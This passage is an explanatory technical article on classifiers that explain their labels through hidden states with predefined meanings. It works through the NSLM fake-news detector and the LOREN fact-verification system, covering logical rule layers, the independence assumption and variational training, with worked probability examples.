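# Hidden states with predefined meanings as explanations of a classifier's decisions

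## What does it mean to explain a label by a hidden state with a fixed meaning?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and gives it one label from a fixed list. For example, a fake-news detector labels a post "real" or "fake". Engineers usually build a classifier by training a neural network on thousands of inputs that already carry the right label. The resulting network is often accurate, but people can almost never tell how it chose a label, because it computes the label from millions of numbers that nobody assigned a meaning to.

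Some classifiers infer a few variables before assigning a label. The designers fix the meaning of each variable in advance, for example "someone altered this image", and write logical rules that connect the variables to the label. If the label is "fake", the variables that triggered the rule can serve as the reasons.

In statistics, a *latent variable* is a variable that a model infers and never observes. A *hidden state* is a latent variable for which the model's designers have defined what each value means. Much of the literature calls it a *concept*. (Deep-learning textbooks also use "hidden state" in a different sense, for any internal vector of a network.) A hidden state is *active* when the model infers that it is present, or that it has the value that triggers a rule. The *rule layer* is the part of the model that applies these rules to the states to compute a label.

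### One post and its three states

*Unveiling Implicit Deceptive Patterns in Multi-modal Fake News via Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Dong, He and colleagues, March 2024) describes the Neuro-Symbolic Latent Model (NSLM), a fake news detector for posts that pair text with an image. The model has three yes/no states, each of which stands for a way of making a fake.

*Image manipulation* means someone altered the picture. One post showed Donald Trump holding a gold-plated "Trump bill", but in the original photograph he was holding a pen. *Image repurposing* means the picture is genuine but comes from another context. One photograph was shared as showing Elon Musk with his parents and their maid, but it shows an unnamed mother, daughter and maid in Johannesburg under apartheid. *Cross-modal inconsistency* means the text and the image do not match.

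A post is fake if at least one state is present and real if none is. With $y$ for the label and $z_k$ for the three states, the rule reads:

$$y = \text{Fake} \iff \exists k:\ z_k = \text{Exist}, \qquad y = \text{Real} \iff \forall k:\ z_k = \text{Not Exist}$$

Now take a post from the Chinese platform Weibo. The text is about the ¥20 insurance that people buy along with a plane ticket, much of which covers delays. There is a picture, and before the model runs, a reverse image search collects words from web pages where that picture appears. The search returns "chemotherapy", "treatment" and "liver cancer". NSLM infers that manipulation is absent, inconsistency is present and repurposing is present, and it labels the post fake. The model outputs only the names of the two active states, but a template turns them into a sentence easily enough: *this post is fake because its image does not match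 its text and comes from another context.*

A reader learns from the sentence how somebody put the fake together, but not whether the statement about insurance is true, since neither active state concerns that. The sentence also omits the liver cancer, which was in the input and would probably have interested the reader most. Dong and colleagues think the brevity helps, because people with little time or expertise can act on a short named reason. They may be right, but their experiments measure the model's accuracy, not what readers do with its explanations.

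### Prior and posterior

A model can rarely determine a hidden state with certainty, so it assigns the state a probability that changes with the evidence. The *prior* is the probability before a piece of evidence is taken into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) illustrates the change with photographs of faces. Three of four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one of four people without earrings. Both items are typical of a dressed-up appearance, which is the latent variable, so they tend to occur together even though neither causes the other. The model first uses the photograph alone to set a prior probability that the person is dressed up. When a user tells it that the person is wearing earrings, the probability of "dressed up" rises to its posterior value, and the probability of a necklace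 rises with it.

In the fake-news case, the new evidence is the label. The prior, $p(z \mid x)$, is the probability of the states $z$ given only the post $x$; the posterior, $p(z \mid x, y)$, is their probability given the post and its label $y$. Suppose that each of the three states is present in one post out of five, independently of the others. Of 1,000 posts, 512 then have no state present and are real, and the other 488 are fake. All 200 posts with a manipulated image are among the 488. So learning that a post is fake raises the probability that its image is manipulated from 20% to about 41%, and learning that it is real lowers the probability to zero. The label therefore carries information about states that nobody has annotated, which makes it possible to train a model like NSLM.

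### Names given before training and names given after

Park's model, which classifies photographs of birds, has two sorts of latent variables that people often fail to distinguish. Its 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, had names before training began. Its latent classes start with no names or annotation, and the model forms them from combinations of attributes that tend to occur together. After training, Park looked at the photographs in one class. Brewer's Blackbird made up 56% of them, and the class also contained a crow, a cowbird, a grackle and an ani. The birds belong to three different families, but all of them are uniformly black.

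"All-black bird" is a good name for that class, but someone chose it after looking at examples, and the next photograph could show it to be wrong. A name given before training is more like a specification, which the trained model may or may not meet. Only a class named before training counts as a hidden state here. Naming it in advance also lets designers write a rule about "image manipulation" before the model exists, which they can't do for a class that only forms during training.

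### Highlights and free text

Most explanations of a classifier's decisions take one of two other forms. The first highlights the words or image regions that contributed most to the label. For the insurance post, this might be the word "insurance" and part of the picture. The fault lies in the relation between the text and the picture, which highlighting cannot show, so the reader has to work it out. Many highlights come from *attention*, the weights by which a network combines parts of its input. Liu, Lu and Mou (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches*, argue that even in the optimistic case attention provides no symbolic explanation beyond correlation.

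The other form is a free-text rationale, today usually a paragraph written by a language model. Such a paragraph could mention the liver cancer, and it isn't limited to a list of three. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification*, name source credibility, emotional bias and manipulative writing among the features that language models with image input can analyse. But a language model can write a plausible paragraph whatever led to the label, so the paragraph may have no connection to the decision. *REFLEX*, a paper on explainable fact-checking, describes rationales from existing systems as unfaithful and liable to mislead human judgement. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Fine-grained Deceptive Patterns in Multi-modal Fake News*, dismiss explanations of this sort as "surface causes".

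A hidden state is much cruder than a paragraph, but a person can check it, for example by finding out whether the picture appeared elsewhere first. A person can also perform an *intervention*, which means replacing an inferred state, such as the model's value for "image repurposing", with a value they set and recomputing the label to see whether it changes.

### Where the idea comes from

Programs that predict named attributes first and the label second go back at least to 2009, when Kumar and colleagues built one for recognising faces and Lampert and colleagues built one for identifying animals. Neural networks that predicted the label directly from pixels soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea in a general form. Its models compute $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image $x$ to the states and $f$ predicts the label from the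 states alone.

Each training example for these models consists of an input, the true values of its states and its label. One dataset had 36,369 data points from knee x-rays, with ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, that radiologists had assessed. The other had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with the same kind of attributes that Park later used. Predicting the label through the states did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the root mean square error on a four-level severity grade was 0.418 for the best versions and 0.441 for an ordinary network. It slightly reduced accuracy on the birds, where the models got 19.9% of species wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird attributes out of an ordinary network after training, and got 9.3% of them wrong, while the bottleneck models got about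 3% wrong.

The annotations of the bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species and applied the result to every image of that species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of the frame.

Neuro-symbolic predictors come from a separate line of research that tries to combine neural networks with logical reasoning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys them, with a driving task as its main example. A network takes a dashcam image and outputs probabilities for three states, say 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. A rule layer then applies the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, so the likely output is "stop".

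The training data for such a system usually contain only the images and the correct actions, because annotating every state in every image is expensive. Training therefore penalizes the model only for a wrong decision to stop or go. A model that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light still correctly decides to stop, so training does not penalize the mistake, although it would if the states were annotated.

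Liu and colleagues don't regard the missing annotation as a defect, because they want a model to work out its intermediate steps from the final answer alone. For example, to answer how long the game with the largest host country was, their system has to learn to find the row with the largest area and then read off the duration. They argue that a model trained on those steps as targets is merely learning an extra task and becomes a black box again. This argument seems too strong, since the models of Koh and colleagues are trained on their states and still have to use them.

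*LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, posted in December 2020 and presented at AAAI in 2022) applied unannotated hidden states to fact verification. The system checks a claim against sentences from Wikipedia and gives every phrase in the claim its own hidden state with three possible values: supported, refuted, or not enough information. One refuted phrase is enough to refute the claim. For "Donald Trump won the 2020 election", the phrases are "Donald Trump", "won" and "the 2020 election". The evidence refutes "won", so the claim is refuted and "won" is the explanation. LOREN was trained on about 145,000 claims, with a verdict for each claim but not for its individual phrases. Chen and colleagues considered annotating every phrase too laborious to be realistic.

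NSLM applies LOREN's method to posts with images. Its designers had another reason to do without annotation, since even human annotators often cannot recognise a manipulated or repurposed picture. The model reached 92.5% accuracy on posts from Reddit and 88.5% on posts from Weibo, slightly ahead of the eleven detectors Dong and colleagues compared it with.

Around the same time, *TELLER* (2024) filled in the states another way. It turns experts' knowledge into yes/no questions, which a language model answers with help from tools such as search engines. Another component learns from data which combinations of answers indicate fake news. NSLM's direct successor, GE-NSLM, appeared in December 2025 and adds a large vision-language model and a fourth state, "Others".

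### What has to hold for the explanation to be a good one

The sentence about the insurance post appears to explain why the model made its decision. We must answer three questions to know whether it does, and NSLM's published mistakes alone raise two of them.

*Does the label depend on the states?* One Weibo post said that an eight-year-old child had died in the Boston explosion that day. NSLM correctly labelled it fake but inferred that all three states were absent. By the rule, a post with no active state is real. The *rule-derived label*, the one that follows from the states, was therefore "real", so something other than an active state must have produced the output "fake". The architecture allows this because the network that gives the final label receives the text and image features along with the states. A path from the features to the label that skips the states is a *bypass*, and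 Liu and colleagues make having no bypass a design principle. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it matches what the decision depended on.

A state may not mean what its name says. In the driving task, a model could learn a "red light" state that comes on for both red lights and pedestrians. The model would stop every time it should, and the label would depend entirely on the state. But on a street with a pedestrian and no traffic lights, its explanation would be that the light was red. Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a *reasoning shortcut*. Annotation does not settle whether a state has its intended meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that even states with annotations did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

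*Coverage* is the share of cases whose label the listed states and rules can account for. Another fake post on Weibo showed a genuine mathematics textbook and presented it as what American tenth-graders study. NSLM found no state present and labelled the post real. "Image repurposing" could be stretched to fit, but the reverse image search had returned "Mathematics Textbook", "High School" and "USA", which agree with the text, and recognising the post as fake takes knowledge of American schools. A plainly false sentence beside an authentic and fitting photograph is harder still to cover, because none of the three states is true of it and the rule therefore labels it real. The "Others" state in GE-NSLM can cover posts like these, but a reader who sees only that name still does not know how the post was faked.

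## How do logical rules compute a label from hidden states?

If a network were certain about every state, applying a rule would be trivial: check whether any state is present and output the label. But networks output probabilities, so the rule layer has to turn the probabilities of the states into a probability for the label. The standard method is to list every combination of state values, work out which label each combination entails, and add up the probabilities of the combinations that entail the same label. With $K$ for the rules, $z$ for one full combination of state values and $\models$ for "entail", the formula is

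$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\ (z,\,K)\ \models\ y} p(z \mid x)$$

Logicians call this sum *weighted model counting*. A "model" here is a combination of values that makes a formula true, and its weight is its probability. If the rules don't give every combination exactly one label, Marconato and colleagues divide the sum by a constant so that the probabilities of the labels add up to one.

Under NSLM's rule, a post is fake if any state is present. Suppose the probability is 0.7 for image manipulation, 0.2 for cross-modal inconsistency and 0.1 for image repurposing. If the states are independent, the probability of a combination of present and absent states is the product of their individual probabilities.

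| Manipulation | Inconsistency | Repurposing | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 | Real |
| yes | no | no | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 | Fake |
| no | yes | no | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 | Fake |
| no | no | yes | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 | Fake |
| yes | yes | no | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126 | Fake |
| yes | no | yes | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056 | Fake |
| no | yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 | Fake |
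| yes | yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014 | Fake |

The seven "fake" rows add up to 0.784. Since only one combination makes a post real, it is quicker to compute that one and subtract it from 1, which is how NSLM does it:

$$p(\text{Real}) = \prod_k \big(1 - p(z_k = \text{Exist})\big), \qquad p(\text{Fake}) = 1 - p(\text{Real})$$

Dong and colleagues print their rule as a conjunction, $z_{IM} \land z_{CI} \land z_{IR} \Rightarrow y$. If $y$ means "fake", this describes posts in which all three states are present, a combination with a probability of only 0.014 in the example. The rule they apply is a disjunction, in which a post is fake if it has at least one of manipulation, inconsistency or repurposing. The mistake doesn't affect their model, because the product formula implements the disjunction. They may have been thinking of the rule for real posts, where a conjunction is correct because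 a real post has no manipulation, no inconsistency and no repurposing.

### LOREN's rule for claims

LOREN needs a slightly richer rule because each phrase of a claim has three possible values. A claim is supported if all its phrases are supported, and refuted if at least one phrase is refuted. In every other case there is not enough information. A refuted phrase takes priority over an unknown one, because one false phrase settles the matter whatever the evidence leaves open about the rest. Chen and colleagues turn the rule into products, with $z_i$ for the value of phrase $i$:

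$$p(\text{SUP}) = \prod_i p(z_i = \text{SUP}), \qquad p(\text{REF}) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - p(z_i = \text{REF})\big)$$

$$p(\text{NEI}) = 1 - p(\text{SUP}) - p(\text{REF})$$

Suppose a claim has two phrases. The first is supported with probability 0.8, refuted with 0.1 and unknown with 0.1. The second is supported with 0.3, refuted with 0.5 and unknown with 0.2. There are nine combinations:

| | Second supported (0.3) | Second refuted (0.5) | Second unknown (0.2) |
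|---|---|---|---|
| **First supported (0.8)** | 0.24 → supported | 0.40 → refuted | 0.16 → not enough |
| **First refuted (0.1)** | 0.03 → refuted | 0.05 → refuted | 0.02 → refuted |
| **First unknown (0.1)** | 0.03 → not enough | 0.05 → refuted | 0.02 → not enough |

The claim is supported with probability 0.24, refuted with 0.55 and undecided with 0.21. The products also give 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "supported" and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for "refuted".

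The probability that a whole claim is supported is the product of the probabilities for its phrases, so it shrinks as claims get longer. Claims in LOREN's data have 3.3 phrases on average, and the system accepts up to eight. If each of eight phrases is supported with probability 0.9 and refuted with probability 0.1, the whole claim is supported with probability 0.43 and refuted with probability 0.57. The rules then label the claim "refuted", even though each phrase is very likely supported.

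### When hard and soft rules disagree

The calculations so far use a *soft rule*, which works on the probabilities of the states. A *hard rule* first sets each state to its most likely value and then applies ordinary logic. For the post with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the hard rule also gives "fake", because manipulation is more likely than not.

If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, each state is more likely absent than present, so the hard rule gives "real". The soft rule gives "real" a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294 and "fake" 0.706, so its label is "fake", even though no state is active to explain it.

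The soft rule is working correctly here. If the three probabilities are right and the states are independent, about seven in ten such posts are fake, so "fake" is the better guess. The probabilities justify the label, but they don't justify naming a particular state. An accurate explanation would be something like "someone probably faked this post in one of three ways, and manipulation is the most likely of them", which a list of active states can't express.

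With an "any present" rule, the soft rule gives "fake" whenever the hard rule does, because a single state with a probability above one half pushes the probability of "fake" above one half. But the soft rule can also give "fake" when no state is active. With three equally likely states, this happens when each probability is between about 21% and 50%, and with ten, between about 7% and 50%. So a designer who adds states to cover more kinds of fakery also makes it easier for a post to be labeled "fake" without an active state to explain it.

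This may have happened with the Weibo post about the Boston explosion, which NSLM labelled fake with no active state. The network that gives the final label receives the states as probabilities, so either three middling probabilities or the bypass could have produced "fake". Dong and colleagues suspect that the model had not properly learned the logical constraints. They report which states were active for this post but not the probabilities, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

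A drawback of hard rules is that they discard uncertainty. For example, LOREN checked a claim that described the footballer Ashley Cole as Iranian. The evidence established that he was born in England, which doesn't exclude a second nationality, so the correct verdict was "not enough information". LOREN gave the phrase about his nationality a probability of 0.520 for "refuted" and 0.466 for "not enough information", and the soft rule preserved this near-tie for the whole claim, at 0.522 and 0.464. The verdict was wrong, but the probabilities showed that it was close, whereas a hard rule would have output only "refuted".

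### Where independence comes in

The summation formula needs a probability for each combination of states. NSLM and LOREN both calculate these by multiplying the probabilities of the individual states, which assumes that the states are independent *given the input*. This means that once the model has the post, learning that one state is present would not change the probability of another. The formula itself does not require this assumption, but it lets a network output only $n$ numbers for $n$ yes/no states, instead of one for each of the $2^n$ combinations.

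Assuming that the hidden states are independent can change the label. A picture taken from another context often doesn't match its new text, so repurposing and inconsistency tend to occur together. Suppose each has probability 0.4, they always occur together, and manipulation has probability 0. The post is then fake with probability 0.4, but multiplying as if the states were independent gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, this changes the label from real to fake.

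van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, make the point with a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. A model that has no idea which light is on should give each a probability of one half. But if the two are independent, the forbidden combination "both on" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The only way to bring that down to zero is to declare one of the lights certainly off, so training on the rule pushes the model towards a confidence it has no evidence for. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that this conclusion depends on a non-standard training loss that omits negative examples, and presents experiments in which independence helps learning. The reply concerns how well models learn. It doesn't alter the arithmetic, and no choice of loss lets two independent numbers represent "one or the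 other, but not both" with even odds. How much this matters depends on the input. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) points out that independent probabilities can express the truth when the input fully determines the states, but not in general when part of the scene is out of view. A post whose picture the reverse image search cannot find would seem to be a case of the second kind.

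### What the sum costs

Three yes/no states have 8 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. NSLM and LOREN avoid summing over every combination because "any" and "all" rules reduce to products, but most rules do not. In general, computing the sum is *#P-complete*, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

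The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Training needs the *gradient*, which measures how much the label's probability changes when the probability of each state changes. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proves that computing the gradient exactly is as hard as computing the sum, and that even approximating it with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. The approximation becomes tractable as the network's probabilities approach 0 or 1, but on large problems training may never reach that point. In the paper's experiments, existing approximations without such guarantees performed poorly even on problems small enough to solve exactly.

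The main remedy is *knowledge compilation*: rewriting the rule once, in advance, into a form where every "or" can become an addition and every "and" a multiplication. The original fake-news rule is not in that form. Replacing its "or" with a plus sign gives 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, which is wrong because it counts posts with two states twice. The rule can be restated as three alternatives that exclude one another: manipulation; or no manipulation but inconsistency; or neither of those but repurposing. Now addition works:

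$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.784$$

That takes three terms instead of seven, and the same compiled rule works for every post. For the rule "exactly one of these $n$ outputs is true", compilation reduces the number of steps from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $n$ (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*). But no method can compile every formula into a compact form that allows fast answers to logical queries, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) uses the classical result that implies this limit in its proofs.

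### Rules as a layer and rules as a penalty

A rule can be a *layer* of the model, so that the label is always the result of applying the rule. It can also be a *penalty* added to the training loss when the model's outputs break the rule. The rule is then no longer applied after training. The four best-studied ways of building in rules differ in whether they use a layer or a penalty, and in the kind of logic they use.

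In the programming language DeepProbLog, logical rules form a layer of the classifier. A programmer writes the rules and attaches neural networks to the facts that have to come from data. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) uses the language to add handwritten digits. Suppose the first image is a 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 0 with probability 0.2 and a 1 with probability 0.6. The digits add up to 1 if they are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. This is the summation formula with the digits as hidden states. The rule still applies at test time, so a label that contradicts it gets a probability of exactly zero. Because the rule is an ordinary program, the same digit network can also add longer numbers without further training. DeepProbLog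 has to compute the full sum in both training and testing, although it compiles its rules to reduce the computation.

The *semantic loss* of Xu and colleagues uses the same sum to compute a penalty. This penalty is a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule, and it is added to the training loss. For the post with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty before weighting is 0.24 if its annotated label is "fake" and 1.53 if it is "real". At test time the network predicts alone, which is fast and needs no compiled rule, but its outputs can break the rule. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths on a small grid, with the rule that its output must form a path between the two given points. The penalty raised the share of test outputs that satisfied the rule from 7% to 70%.

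Logic Tensor Networks use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, compute "$a$ and $b$" as $ab$ and "$a$ or $b$" as $a + b - ab$. Chaining "or" over 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.784 again, but the agreement with probability is fragile. For "there exists", the framework uses a generalised mean, and with the exponent set to 2 the same three numbers give

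$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}{3}} \approx 0.42$$

In fuzzy logic, a rule's degree of truth can depend on its wording. "Some state is present" and "the first, second or third state is present" mean the same thing for three states, yet one has a degree of truth of 0.42 and the other 0.784. Even "$a$ and $a$" has a lower degree of truth than "$a$", at 0.49 against 0.7. Xu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried two fuzzy versions of the "exactly one" rule. One was constantly equal to 1 and the other almost so, which left the network nothing to learn from. Fuzzy logic does, however, avoid the sum over combinations. According to Marconato and colleagues, Logic Tensor Networks take the most likely state values at test time and choose the label that best satisfies the rules. The result can still violate the rules if the state values already do, for instance if a traffic light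 is predicted to be both red and green.

*Abductive learning* uses the rule during training to infer hidden states from the annotated label. In the procedure described in *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025), the system first checks whether the states inferred by the network entail that label. If they don't, it lists the combinations that would, selects the one most consistent with the network's output, and retrains the network as if that combination were true. If a post is annotated "fake" and the network gives manipulation a probability of 0.4 and the other two states 0.3 each, the inferred combination has no state present and entails "real". The system therefore looks through the seven other combinations. "Manipulation alone" is the most probable at 0.196, so the network learns to treat the post as manipulated. If the picture was actually repurposed, the network has learned an error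 that later rounds can reinforce.

In its usual form, abductive learning applies a hard rule to the inferred states at test time, and the rule determines the label. The rule doesn't need a differentiable approximation because training doesn't compute gradients through it, but the search for compatible combinations of states can be long. The early version in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) instead fed the results of the logic into another neural network, which made the final decision, to allow for noise in the data.

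For the post with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the choice of method alone can change the label:

| Method | Rules at test time | Label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Soft rule computes the label | Fake (0.706) | The sum, in training and at test time |
| Semantic loss | None | Whatever the network outputs | The sum, in training only |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Fuzzy rule on the most likely states | Real | Results that depend on how the rule is written |
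| Abductive learning | Hard rule on the most likely states | Real | Search for compatible states in training |

LOREN and NSLM apply their logical rules as a penalty during training. In both, a neural network with a bypass produces the final label, while product formulas compute a separate label from the rules. The distillation loss, a term in the training loss, penalises the network when its label departs from the rule-derived one, but nothing forces the two labels to match after training.

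LOREN's designers could have made the rule binding by outputting its label instead of the network's, and Chen and colleagues report figures that show roughly how much accuracy would have been lost. On 19,998 development claims, the network's label was correct 81.1% of the time, the soft rule's 79.7% and the hard rule's 76.5%. The soft rule would thus have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, but the label would always have followed from the probabilities of the phrases. The hard rule would have lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, but every refuted claim would have had at least one refuted phrase.

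## How are the hidden states learned when only the label is annotated?

The rules need a probability for every state, but LOREN and NSLM have to learn their states from inputs and labels alone. The rules connect the labels to the states.

### Why the annotations are missing

Labels often come with the source. In the Weibo dataset, the real posts come from Xinhua News Agency and the fake ones from Weibo's own rumour-debunking system. Finding out *how* somebody faked a post takes far more work. *Each Fake News is Fake in its Own Way* used a team of 17 trained people to annotate this for a dataset with 2,004 fake posts. Three annotators judged each post by majority vote, and the team discussed contested posts and annotated them again. Annotating LOREN's training set would take much more work, because it contains about 480,000 phrases.

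Dong and colleagues did without annotation because people often cannot see these states in a post, a problem that more money would not solve. The annotators of Guo and colleagues worked from articles by professional fact-checkers, who had already gathered the evidence for them.

### What a label reveals about the states

The label "real" allows only one of the eight combinations of NSLM's states, so a real post is in effect fully annotated. The label "fake" allows the other seven. In LOREN, a claim with three phrases has 27 combinations, of which "supported" allows 1, "not enough information" allows 7 and "refuted" allows 19. About 55% of LOREN's training claims are supported, so the label determines the state of every phrase in more than half the data. But "fake" and "refuted", the labels that most need explaining, narrow down the states the least.

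The label still gives some information about the hidden states. For the post with probabilities of 0.7 for manipulation, 0.2 for inconsistency and 0.1 for repurposing, the label "fake" raises them to 0.89, 0.26 and 0.13. These are the original probabilities divided by the soft rule's output, 0.784. Training a network to give the right label through the soft rule pushes each state up in proportion to that rise, so the most probable state gets the largest push, whether or not it is the right one.

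Training on real posts helps correct the network when it learns a misleading cue. If it treats heavy compression as a sign of manipulation, each heavily compressed real post pushes the probability of manipulation back down. This works only to the extent that real posts lack the hidden states, and sometimes they don't. For example, a news agency may illustrate a true story with a file photograph from an earlier event. The photograph arguably meets the definition of image repurposing, but the label "real" trains the model to mark that state absent.

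A correct label is also weak evidence that the states behind it are correct. In Liu and colleagues' table questions, a program that picks four operations and four columns at random from a table with ten rows and ten columns has about one chance in 13 million of finding the right steps, but one chance in a hundred of landing on the right cell. When they trained their model on answers alone, it got 75.8% of the answers right but only 49.5% of the step sequences. When they first pretrained its choice of columns on the imperfect output of another network, the figures rose to 99.8% and 97.6%. LOREN's prior gives it a similar imperfect hint about its hidden states, but NSLM has no such hint.

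### The training objective

Both models treat the label as the output of a neural network that receives the states $z$ and the input $x$. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in this network, the probability of the annotated label $y$ is a sum over all combinations of states:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(y \mid z, x)\; p(z \mid x)$$

This resembles the sum that a rule layer computes, except that a rule sets $p(y \mid z)$ to 0 or 1, while the network can give any value in between. Training should maximize $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the annotated labels.

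The classical method is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It alternates between two steps: compute the posterior probability of the states from the input and the label, then update the network as if those probabilities were annotations. The posterior is

$$p_\theta(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid z, x)\; p(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z'} p_\theta(y \mid z', x)\; p(z' \mid x)}$$

and its denominator requires running the label network on every combination of states. For a claim with eight phrases there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ of them, and Chen and colleagues give the size of this space as their reason for avoiding the exact posterior. Dong and colleagues give a similar reason, but it is hard to accept for NSLM. The expensive image and text features need computing only once per post, and running a two-layer label network eight times is cheap. NSLM could have used the exact sum.

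Instead, both models use an approximation that *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) developed for the harder case of continuous latent variables, where the sum becomes an intractable integral. A second network, the *encoder*, is trained to output an approximate posterior $q_\phi$. The method is called *amortised* inference because one network serves all inputs, so there is no need to work out a separate approximation for each. In LOREN and NSLM, the encoder receives the input and the true label, so its output is $q_\phi(z \mid x, y)$. The network that predicts the label is the *decoder*.

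The objective follows from Bayes' rule. For any combination $z$,

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_\theta(y \mid z, x) + \log p(z \mid x) - \log p_\theta(z \mid x, y)$$

The left side does not contain $z$, so averaging the right side over combinations drawn from $q_\phi$ changes nothing. Adding and subtracting $\log q_\phi$ then gives

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid z, x)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)}_{\text{divergence from the prior}} + \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x, y)\big)}_{\text{error of the encoder}}$$

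$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Computing the encoder's error requires the exact posterior, but the error is never negative, so leaving it out gives a quantity that cannot exceed $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Raising the ELBO raises a guaranteed minimum for the log-probability of the correct label.

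As *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022) explains, the bound is exact only if the encoder can express the true posterior. The encoders of LOREN and NSLM cannot, because they treat the states as independent given the input *and the label*. Even states that start out independent become dependent once the label is known. In the example, a post known to be fake has an inconsistency with probability 0.26. If we also learn that nobody manipulated the image, the probability rises to 0.71, because something else must have made the post fake.

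If a strict rule replaced the decoder, training would push the encoder into the same false certainty as in the traffic light model. Leaving all three states uncertain gives some probability to "all absent", which is impossible for a fake post, so the reconstruction term becomes minus infinity unless the encoder treats one state as certain. The bound is highest when that state is manipulation, at $\log 0.7 = -0.36$, compared with a true value of $\log 0.784 = -0.24$. The approximation therefore gives manipulation a probability of 1, while the exact posterior is 0.89. A neural decoder creates a weaker pressure toward certainty, but it could still lead the model to present one state as definitely present when the evidence only makes it likely.

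### Why the bound is not enough

In Kingma and Welling's models, the decoder has to rebuild the whole input, for example every pixel of an image, so the latent variables must carry a lot of information. In LOREN and NSLM, the decoder has to rebuild only a label with two or three possible values. It also receives features of the input, which are often enough to predict the label without the hidden states. The bound is then close to its maximum if the encoder copies the prior and the decoder doesn't use the states.

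LOREN's results suggest that something like this happens. Its prior comes from a ready-made model, and applying the soft rule to that model's raw output gives the correct label for 53.4% of claims. When Chen and colleagues trained LOREN on the bound alone, the rule-derived label was correct for 51.9%, no better than the untrained prior. The decoder's own label was correct for 81.1%, so the model had learned to verify claims while learning almost nothing about their phrases.

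### A teacher built from the rule

The distillation loss in both models is meant to make the states matter. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, introduced *rule distillation* for ordinary classifiers without hidden states. One of their rules concerns film reviews and similar texts: in a sentence of the form "A but B", the sentiment of the whole should match that of B. At every training step they take the network's own prediction, called the *student*, and shift it towards the rule to obtain a *teacher*:

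$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \exp\{-C\lambda\,(1 - r(y))\}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the degree to which label $y$ satisfies the rule, and $C\lambda$ is the rule's strength. Suppose the network assigns "positive" a probability of 0.6 for the sentence "the acting is fine but the plot is dreadful" and 0.1 for the clause after "but". In the paper's fuzzy logic, "positive" then satisfies the rule to degree 0.55 and "negative" to degree 0.95. With a strength of 4, the teacher's probability for "positive" is 0.23. The student then trains on both the annotated label and the teacher's prediction.

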